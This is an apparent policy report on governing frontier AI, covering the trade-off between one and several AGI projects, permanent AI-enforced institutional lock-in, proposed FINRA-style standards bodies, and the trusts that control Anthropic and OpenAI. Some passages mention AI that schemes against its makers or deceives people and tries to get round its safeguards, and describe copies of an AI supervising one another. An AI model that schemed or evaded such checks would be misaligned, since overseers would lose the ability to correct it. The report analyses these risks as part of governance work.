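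Suppose each project has a 20 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to make advanced AI safe. The chance that at least one of five independent projects succeeds is then 67 per cent. But more projects also increase the risk of disaster. Another commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some catastrophic ones. If each draw carries a 5 per cent risk, three draws carry a risk of about 14 per cent.

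The choice between one AI project and several therefore depends on whether a single success could protect everyone or a single failure could ruin everyone. Davidson thought one responsible company might protect the rest by sharing a solution, or by producing strong evidence that ordinary training leads AI to scheme against its makers. He expected this benefit to outweigh the danger from a careless company for the next few years, but thought the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. He later became more worried about racing, and guessed that two projects were better than either one or six.

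A permanent halt would be much worse than either of these losses. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It would take an institution that nobody could remove to cause this, because governments can change a slow regulator's rules and other countries can ignore them.

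*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a longer Forethought report, argues that AGI could make such an institution possible. Past governments have fallen to invasion, rebellion, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. A world government would have no foreign invaders. AI systems do not age, and if they replaced soldiers and officials, the government would not depend on people who might turn against it.

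The institution would first need to preserve its aims. It could store them in an AI mind that it could consult about new situations, and keep many copies of that mind around the world. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be corrupt about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

A copied AI system's aims can still drift as it learns. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start fresh copies of the original system, brief each differently and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If a philosophical idea kept changing the systems' aims, the institution could ban it. It could even try to stay in power by halting all technological and social change, so that no situation arose that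 its founders had not foreseen.

*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The argument requires AI that reliably pursues the institution's aims, which nobody yet knows how to build, and an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. With both, the institution could probably last for millions of years. It would not necessarily stagnate. A tyranny might develop every possible technology, which Bostrom would class as a "flawed realisation" rather than stagnation.

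Critics who fear that a central institution could impose a permanent halt have to rely on an argument about future technology, because there is no historical example of an institution that would not break. The slow, brittle bodies that Cihon and colleagues describe are poor evidence for this danger, since they depend on people and member states and can break when circumstances change.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation, which Cihon and colleagues suggest, would make it easier to replace a slow body before it blocked progress. Licensing a second team that uses a different method would preserve some independent attempts. A permanent halt requires worldwide dominance, so exit rights could prevent it if a country that left kept enough AI and military power to defend itself.

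*AGI and Lock-in* also considers an institution that is stable against everything except chosen sources of change, such as democratic votes. Some such stability may be necessary to prevent a worse regime from taking over permanently. But the founders would have to build in the votes, or term limits for the leaders, before the institution became dominant, because afterwards nobody could force it to accept them.

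## Expert standards bodies under government supervision

A government that wants to check AI models before release needs people who can find the dangers in them, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. One way around this is to create a private body of experts that the industry funds and a government agency supervises, and to give its rules the force of law. American law calls such a body a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Thomas notes that Congress has used SROs for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing, where ordinary agencies could not keep up with technical change. In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury secretary each took up the idea for AI.

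### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA.

FINRA writes its own rules but needs the SEC's approval before they take effect. On January 22, it filed changes to its rules on underwriting terms and private placements. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) published them five days later. The SEC can also add to or delete from the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises, though it rarely does. An approved rule binds every member as law. FINRA's own staff enforce it, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.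 A purely private body, such as the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its content decisions, has no such legal backing.

According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has between 22 and 25 members. Ten come from the industry, one is the chief executive, and the rest are members of the public. Governors serve three-year terms, usually no more than two in a row. When Thomas wrote in July, public governors outnumbered industry governors by twelve to ten.

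Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC on November 2 to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The current public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor, and FINRA argues that the conflicts of interest behind that action ended when the predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market. Because an SRO can ask its supervisor to remove a safeguard in its by-laws, a public majority on a board modelled on FINRA's would be more secure if it were set in statute.

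### The proposals of summer 2026

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. A model would count as "Frontier-class" once it reached certain scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) chosen by the body. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt, but foreign and open-weight models could be covered if they scored highly enough.

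At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios that he wanted the body working within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

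Google had proposed a similar structure, called "FARO", in June. The company prefers that developers certify themselves to the industry body, whereas Hassabis wants the body to test the models. According to Thomas, Google's paper also describes a longer-term system for foreign models, in which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

The third plan came from inside the administration. Bloomberg reported on July 17 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources said the plan would give a larger part in setting safety standards to AI companies, which were tired of erratic government orders, and to Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted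 cyberattacks. The sources did not make clear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

| | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as of July | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | Developers whose models reach benchmark scores that the body sets | Leading AI companies, with no published threshold | Anyone maintaining a model above 10^26 training operations |
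| Supervisor | Federal government, agency unnamed | SEC | A new agency within the Commerce Department |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unknown | Independent majority of two or three seats |
| Money | Mostly industry | Unknown | Levy on providers of computing power |
| Legal force | Voluntary, then compulsory | Unclear | Compulsory under a statute |

Companies that rarely agree supported the idea. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the heads of Block and Box endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's version. Their support is weak evidence that the design would protect the public, because the government had just forced Anthropic to disable two models and pressed OpenAI to change a third, so almost any predictable regulator would have looked better to them. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump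 on technology, took the opposite view. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American systems, he blamed this on America "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models.

### Thomas's design

Hassabis and Bessent left open most of the details that would determine whether such a body worked. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, tries to supply them.

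Membership would be compulsory for anyone maintaining a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train. Because this figure measures the size of the training run and is a poor guide to what the model can do, the supervisor would update it and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The supervisor could also designate as a member any company that had plainly arranged its business to stay below the threshold. Thomas gives these powers to the supervisor rather than the SRO because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, so established companies would gain from drawing the boundary to suit themselves. Hassabis's version lacks this protection because the body he proposes would set its own benchmarks.

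Developers would jointly elect the industry governors. If each company appointed its own, the board would grow too large and a single company could more easily push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors, who would be barred from having a material business relationship with any member company, would hold a majority of two or three seats.

A committee with an independent majority would nominate each new independent governor. The candidate would then need the support of most industry governors and, separately, of most sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Thomas wants this double approval because he thinks independent governors will be effective only if the industry respects them. But it also gives the industry a veto over its own overseers. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block a candidate whom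 every independent governor supported, and a known critic of the companies might never win a seat. No independent governors would be in place to approve the first ones, so Congress would have to name them in the statute or set up a selection committee.

Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board, but Thomas would put most of the expertise in the staff. Technical staff would draft the rules, enforcement staff would examine the companies, and the governors would approve rules and settle disputes. Thomas would therefore choose governors for their judgement and political skill, and thinks they should resemble activist investors more than eminent academics.

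Left alone, an SRO might write only the minimum that the law required. To prevent this, Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's answer is inadequate. For example, the supervisor could give the SRO six months to write a rule on AI systems that carry out AI research, and impose its own rule if the SRO sent back a page of general principles. Knowing this, the industry would usually prefer to do the drafting. The federal energy regulator can already order its SRO to propose a standard on a given matter, but it cannot punish a poor response. Thomas would add powers like the SEC's to close that gap.

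Each developer would appoint safety officers to a committee with members from every company, and these officers could report emerging dangers directly to the SRO's board. The electricity grid's SRO has a similar committee. The AI SRO could require anyone who signs off a safety evaluation to hold a licence it issues. Officers could lose this licence for approving a careless evaluation, but if they lost their job for refusing to sign, they could still use it at another company.

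The SRO would need a large budget, because good AI engineers earn roughly $1 million a year by Thomas's estimate. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Spreading the cost this way would give each developer less leverage over the SRO's funding. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of computing, for instance, would raise $100 million, enough to pay 100 such engineers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate.

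Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified its American version. Open-weight models need different treatment, because their makers have no reason to submit them and may be beyond the reach of US courts. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed its tests, and a business that deployed one would have to attest that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. These rules would constrain businesses more effectively than individuals. Thomas accepts that a determined person could still access a foreign model, but says businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

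### One model from submission to appeal

Suppose a developer has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and wants its own engineers to use it before any customer does. Its licensed safety officer signs off on the company's evaluations and submits the model to the SRO. Examiners then run safety tests and audit how the company selected its data, trained the model, and plans to monitor it in use.

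The model passes the biological tests, but the examiners conclude that it would help an unskilled person break into a company's network. The developer objects that the examiners had switched off filters that real users would face. The two sides first try to settle on a remedy rather than a punishment, which might be extra tests or closer monitoring. If they cannot agree, the case goes to formal adjudication, which Thomas would reserve for rare, intractable disputes. The developer can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

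The supervisor could also act against the developer directly. Thomas expects it to concentrate on major violations because its staff and money would be limited. It might respond to these by suspending a model already in use or imposing a large fine. The possibility of such action gives the SRO a reason to act first, and the supervisor could punish an SRO that neglected its duty.

This procedure improves on the June directive against Anthropic because the developer would know which rule it had allegedly broken and could put its case to someone other than the official who made the decision. But Thomas sets no time limits for the appeals. A company that won in court after a year might already have replaced the model, so most companies would probably accept the examiners' terms even when they thought them wrong.

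Thomas counts rivalry between members as an advantage, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and at least one developer will usually want a given rule enforced. Rivalry is more of a problem in appeals, where industry governors might decide whether a competitor may release its product. The independent majority reduces this danger, and requiring governors with a direct stake to recuse themselves would reduce it further.

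### Why a private board after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could in principle create an ordinary agency instead. Thomas sees one advantage in a private board because of a recent change in constitutional law. For decades after a 1935 Supreme Court ruling, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from being fired over policy disagreements. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, ended that protection.

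Thomas concludes that formal independence no longer matters when choosing a supervisor, because any agency will follow the party in power. He looks for expertise instead. The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers. A new agency could take years to set up. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, and keep it in the Commerce Department. He would separate it from the standards institute that now houses it, because the institute is not a regulator.

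By contrast, the president could not remove the SRO's governors; only the board could. Their staggered terms would last more than four years, so a president could not expect the whole board to be replaced in one term.

This protects the governors' jobs better than their decisions. A president could replace the head of the supervising agency, which would approve every rule and the SRO's budget. A hostile supervisor could block new rules and keep the SRO short of money without dismissing anyone. It might also request rules it knew the SRO would resist and then impose its own. Thomas would limit this by confining the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, requiring public comment and stated reasons, and letting courts review disputes. With those limits, a new president would probably find it easier to stop the SRO from tightening its rules than to rewrite the ones already in force.

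Congress could not solve the problem by removing the supervisor, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a private body's rules cannot become law without government approval. Some courts have suggested that the government must also be able to edit the rules. A statute that gave the board more freedom would therefore be more open to constitutional challenge. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Frazier shares Thomas's premise that existing government systems can neither detect the risks of advanced models nor judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate.

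### Objections and conditions

Stanger objects that such a body would test models but leave their ownership unchanged. A model could pass every test and still run on its developer's own infrastructure, under access terms the developer could change the next day. She is right about the scope of these plans. Thomas's board would make rules against catastrophic risk, but his design would not require a company to serve a customer it had refused. Hassabis's essay contains a partial answer, which is to treat the standards body as a technical institution and involve every part of society in questions about the economy and which values to live by. This division of labour is reasonable if other institutions take up those questions, but his plan does not create any such institutions.

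Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, uses the history of finance to argue for a similar limit. In a 2026 article on financial crises and AI self-regulation, he says SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas could accept much of this, since the government supervisor in his proposal can write rules and punish companies when the SRO does not. Steele's objection applies more strongly to the early, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan.

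Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body on FINRA's model could be reasonable but set conditions for trusting it. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. Their article, for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 crisis. They also doubt that a public majority is enough, because the interests of public members can shift over time. They would split the work three ways:

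- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Industry money would pay for shared testing equipment.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

Thomas's levy only partly meets the first condition. It would weaken any single developer's influence, but Google and Microsoft sell computing power as well as developing AI, so the industry would still fund the rule-writing. Thomas could fairly reply that a bond issuer could take its business to a more generous agency, while a developer could not choose another SRO or refuse the levy. The comparison with credit ratings therefore fits a voluntary market for evaluators better than a compulsory body.

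Evaluators also need guaranteed access. Each company currently decides what evaluators may see, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of both funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A statute like Thomas's would make such an agreement largely unnecessary.

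A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They expect officials to classify more and more if nobody defines the levels beforehand. A small group with security clearances could tell the evaluators about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

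The science of evaluating models is a harder problem for all these plans. Models outgrow benchmarks, and a system may change the week after it is certified. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and say openly that early results are provisional. The provisional nature of those results counts against Hassabis's plan to make passing compulsory soon. Thomas's audits of training and monitoring are closer to what Nguyen and colleagues want, although he too would require a model to pass tests before use.

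Finally, they would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for work on issues such as privacy. Otherwise, they expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept the judgement of an American body funded by its own industry. Thomas argues only against giving votes to foreign companies, so a statute could adopt both positions.

More broadly, he replies to critics that every form of regulation risks capture by industry or excessive caution, and that an SRO at least gives each side some means of checking the other. He concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency million-dollar salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but he doubts that it would, because it has repeatedly combined these features in SROs but never given them to a direct regulator.

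### The state of the plans in December 2026

Members of Congress have nevertheless turned to direct regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

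The administration drafted an executive order to create an SRO for the leading developers and circulated it internally. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas had suggested that the president start instead by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body with protection from antitrust law. CAISI would approve the body's standards, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that met them.

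The White House is instead building on the September accord. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). In early December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will pay for outside scrutiny, as FINRA's members do, but it will choose its own auditor and write its own standards.

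## Trusts and foundations that control an AI company

The auditors required by the September accord will report inside each company, so the response to a bad report will depend largely on the directors. Investors choose the directors in most companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate body with a public purpose that chooses most or all of them.

### Separating control from profit

An ordinary share combines a claim on a company's profits with a vote on who runs it, so investors tend to elect directors who will make them money. Technology founders often weaken this link by keeping extra votes for themselves. Of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But founders usually own a lot of stock, so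 they still gain when profits rise. Stewardship inside a company goes further by giving votes to people who have no claim on the profits.

Suppose delaying a model by six months would cost its developer $5 billion. A director elected by investors has a strong reason to release it on time. A trustee who owns no stock loses nothing by waiting, but also gains nothing by judging the danger correctly. A company cannot easily fix this with better incentives, because benefit to society is too open-ended a goal, as Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

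Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This can matter in a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter as an example. Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

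The directors of a public benefit corporation decide for themselves what counts as a benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. Anthropic created its trust to fill that gap.

Foundations already control some large companies, but most have an easier task than those that control an AI company. Bosch has no outside investors to overrule. Novo Nordisk has them, but Fried and Reiter consider its foundation's mission closely aligned with the investors' interests. They know of only three firms where self-appointed guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

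### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, describes the company's present structure. The trust owns a single share of a special class. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder questions, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The company sold shares to the public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

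At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

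Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold its stock directly. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a trustee might still hope for a job at the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, vacated his seat in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would remove the doubt.

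The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce the special share's 50.1% vote.

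While all seven founders remain, four of them can direct the special share. If a majority cannot agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The special share disappears once the founders' joint holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to run it after enough of them leave.

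Employees other than the founders receive another class of stock that lets them vote on only a few matters. That limited vote becomes important if the trustees and the founders come into conflict.

### Who prevails in three decisions

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that every trustee considers too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid it. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the executives against the release, urge the directors they elected to stop it, and replace those who refuse. If four of the seven directors vote to block the release, the executives must obey.

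Management would therefore prevail by default, and the trustees would have to act quickly to change the result. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a rule from before the share sale that gave the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary release may not count as a transfer, because customers use the model without receiving its weights. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Theo Francis, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article translated in Bilanz, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The publicly described way for the trust to influence a release is through the directors.

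The trust has more power over whether to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The board normally makes this decision, and the trust chooses four of its seven members. The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote in board meetings and no power to remove the trust's directors. If all four wanted to remove Amodei, they could outvote the other three.

But by early October the trustees had still not replaced Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, who had resigned in May. By leaving his seat empty, they gave up their majority for at least four months. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. Amodei could not have broken a tie over his own job because of the conflict of interest, but a motion to dismiss him would presumably have failed without a majority. On other questions, such as whether to delay a model, he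 could have decided a tied vote.

The founders have the advantage in amending the trust. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as Morley and colleagues (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The required majority was to rise over time. Anthropic called this stockholder power a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing that the founders and the employees can now together overrule the trust.

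If he is right, the founders would win a final dispute if the employees supported them, and otherwise the trust would survive. Neither ordinary investors nor the trustees would decide the outcome. This could make the employees the trust's real protectors, but many of them own stock and would lose money if the trustees held back a profitable model. The design therefore lets people with a large financial interest take control back from trustees who have none.

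The new structure also changes the argument for the kill switch. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried as saying in June that trustees who feared dismissal by investors would "back off" before doing serious harm. Trustees now have less reason to fear investors, but more to fear the executives of the company they are supposed to oversee.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the lesson of 2023

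OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board later controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and the board reinstated him within days. All but one of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Several of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left OpenAI and started companies that could compete with it.

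The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. An AI company's value depends heavily on a few hundred people whom rivals would gladly hire, so those employees can often get a decision reversed by threatening to leave, even when they have no formal power over it. Anthropic's trustees would face the same danger if they removed Amodei, and Anthropic's employees could vote as well as threaten to leave.

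Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for two decades. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold its securities. The next year Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed their investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

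Two failures are a small sample. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled a subsidiary, so the parent company could bypass them and eventually spin off the whole ice cream business, whereas Anthropic's trust sits above the entire company. No one can know how OpenAI would have treated safety if its directors had never tried to dismiss Altman. Still, the cases show that trustees can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Fried, who has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, does not claim that trustees always fail.

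OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power over the company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | A majority | All |
| Power over a release | Advice, and pressure through the directors it elected | Its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions |
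| Stake in the company | None | About 26% of the shares at the 2025 restructuring |
| Overlap with the company's board | No trustee was a director in October 2026 | Nearly every Foundation director is also a company director |
| Outside supervision | No public authority with a special role | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

The Foundation has the legal power to stop a release on safety grounds or replace Altman, even if OpenAI's executives object. Whether it would use that power is less certain. Almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors would usually be reviewing decisions they had already approved as company directors. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board. The Foundation's large shareholding gives it another reason to care about profit, although the money would go to its charitable work.

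State supervision is the Foundation's main advantage over the trust. The attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and OpenAI would need their agreement to weaken the 2025 terms. Fried would not be surprised if the company asked for changes to make its shares easier to sell. The attorneys general could refuse, whereas no public official could block such changes at Anthropic.

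### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook's Oversight Board is a weaker kind of steward with a longer record. It began work in 2020, hearing appeals over whether particular posts should stay up. The company put $130 million into an independent trust to fund the board, and promised another $150 million in 2022. Facebook could not cut off a member's pay over a ruling it disliked, and the board ruled against the company many times.

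Facebook's Oversight Board had a narrow remit. Its decisions on individual posts bound the company unless obeying them would break the law, but its advice on general policy did not. The board also depended on Facebook for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Later that year the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

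In January 2025 Meta announced, without consulting its Oversight Board, that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights, but the board had no power to restore the old rules. It could still tell Meta to remove a post, but only under rules that Meta could rewrite.

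Meta's Oversight Board had secure funding and respected members, but it did not control the decisions that mattered most. Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position when they only advise on a release. However, they can also choose directors, which the Oversight Board never could. Meta's conduct is therefore good evidence about how companies treat advice, but weaker evidence about the trust as a whole.

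### The arguments for and against trusting the trustees

Defenders of internal stewards can point to their speed. A trust can act under an existing charter as soon as its trustees learn of a problem, while a supervised industry body would first need a statute, a staff and a rule. Trustees can also discuss commercial secrets and unreleased models that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. Fried and Reiter acknowledge these potential benefits, since governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology.

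The defenders' best argument is that the trust protects Anthropic from investor pressure. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any ballot. Amazon and Google are among the partners that hold non-voting stock. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to sell a dangerous model therefore could not replace the board to get their way. But the founders' share already provides much of this protection, so the trust adds most when the founders themselves want to take the risk, or after they have gone.

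Critics reply that nobody outside the trust chooses the trustees. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals", people who act for others but answer only to themselves. Trustees who choose their own successors can also pass on their blind spots. According to the filing, the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees has made a career in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The broader objection, that even well-chosen experts should not rule, applies to many other institutions too.

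The trustees' knowledge is also less reliable than defenders suggest. At least three of the four have demanding jobs elsewhere, and they must rely largely on the company to tell them what its models can do. If executives understated a danger, the trustees might see no reason to intervene. They would depend less on the company if they had their own technical staff or a right to question employees in private.

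Outside enforcement is weaker still. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company and sufficiently large groups of stockholders may enforce the trust agreement. The trust exists to restrain these same parties. A member of the public who thought the trustees had neglected their purpose would have no comparable right. The critique also says that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

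Even a trust that worked perfectly would bind only one company. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without such guardians to take up any profitable opportunity that a guarded company abandoned. This limit is serious when the danger comes from the least careful developer, though a company that held back could still avoid causing the harm itself.

### What would count as proof

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos does not settle the dispute, because its executives wanted the restriction. As Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". A trust is tested only when the people running the company are also unwilling to accept that cost.

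The most convincing evidence that a trust can bind its company would be a public refusal that lasted. For example, Anthropic's executives might propose to sell a new model, and the directors elected by the trust might block the sale while a competitor sold something similar. The trust would have bound the company if the block was still in force a year later and the founders and employees had neither amended the trust nor forced the trustees out. If they had instead overruled the trustees within a week, as OpenAI's staff in effect did to its directors in 2023, critics would have been right that the trust could not bind the company.

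Outsiders would need to know that the disagreement had occurred. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. A future edition could record what the trustees opposed and what happened next. Years without open conflict would prove little, because the trustees might be influencing decisions in private or never asking for anything the founders would refuse. Ben & Jerry's went about two decades without open conflict before its first public test.

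## Partnerships of states that build AI together

Foreign governments have no say in choosing an American company's trustees, and they had none in June when a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. According to TechNews' *拒絕 AI 壟斷，中等強國組「開源聯盟」奪回全球科技主權* (2026), Mozilla's president cited the suspension as an example of what can go wrong when a few governments or companies control infrastructure that everyone uses. Some researchers think states should respond by building advanced AI together. Their proposals differ over who would own the project and whether anyone else could still compete with it.

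### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for the "bridge powers" to form a partnership without the United States or China. Bridge powers are mid-sized economies with real AI capacity but no frontier programme of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the memo's 29 authors.

They think these countries must currently choose between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI depends on a supplier whose government could copy its sensitive data, cut off the service, keep the best models at home or demand worse terms of trade. A country that avoids foreign AI falls behind others in productivity, science and weapons. Dependency is most serious in public services such as tax collection, because people can't opt out of them, whereas a firm can change its supplier.

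The memo compares four ways for a bridge power to get frontier AI:

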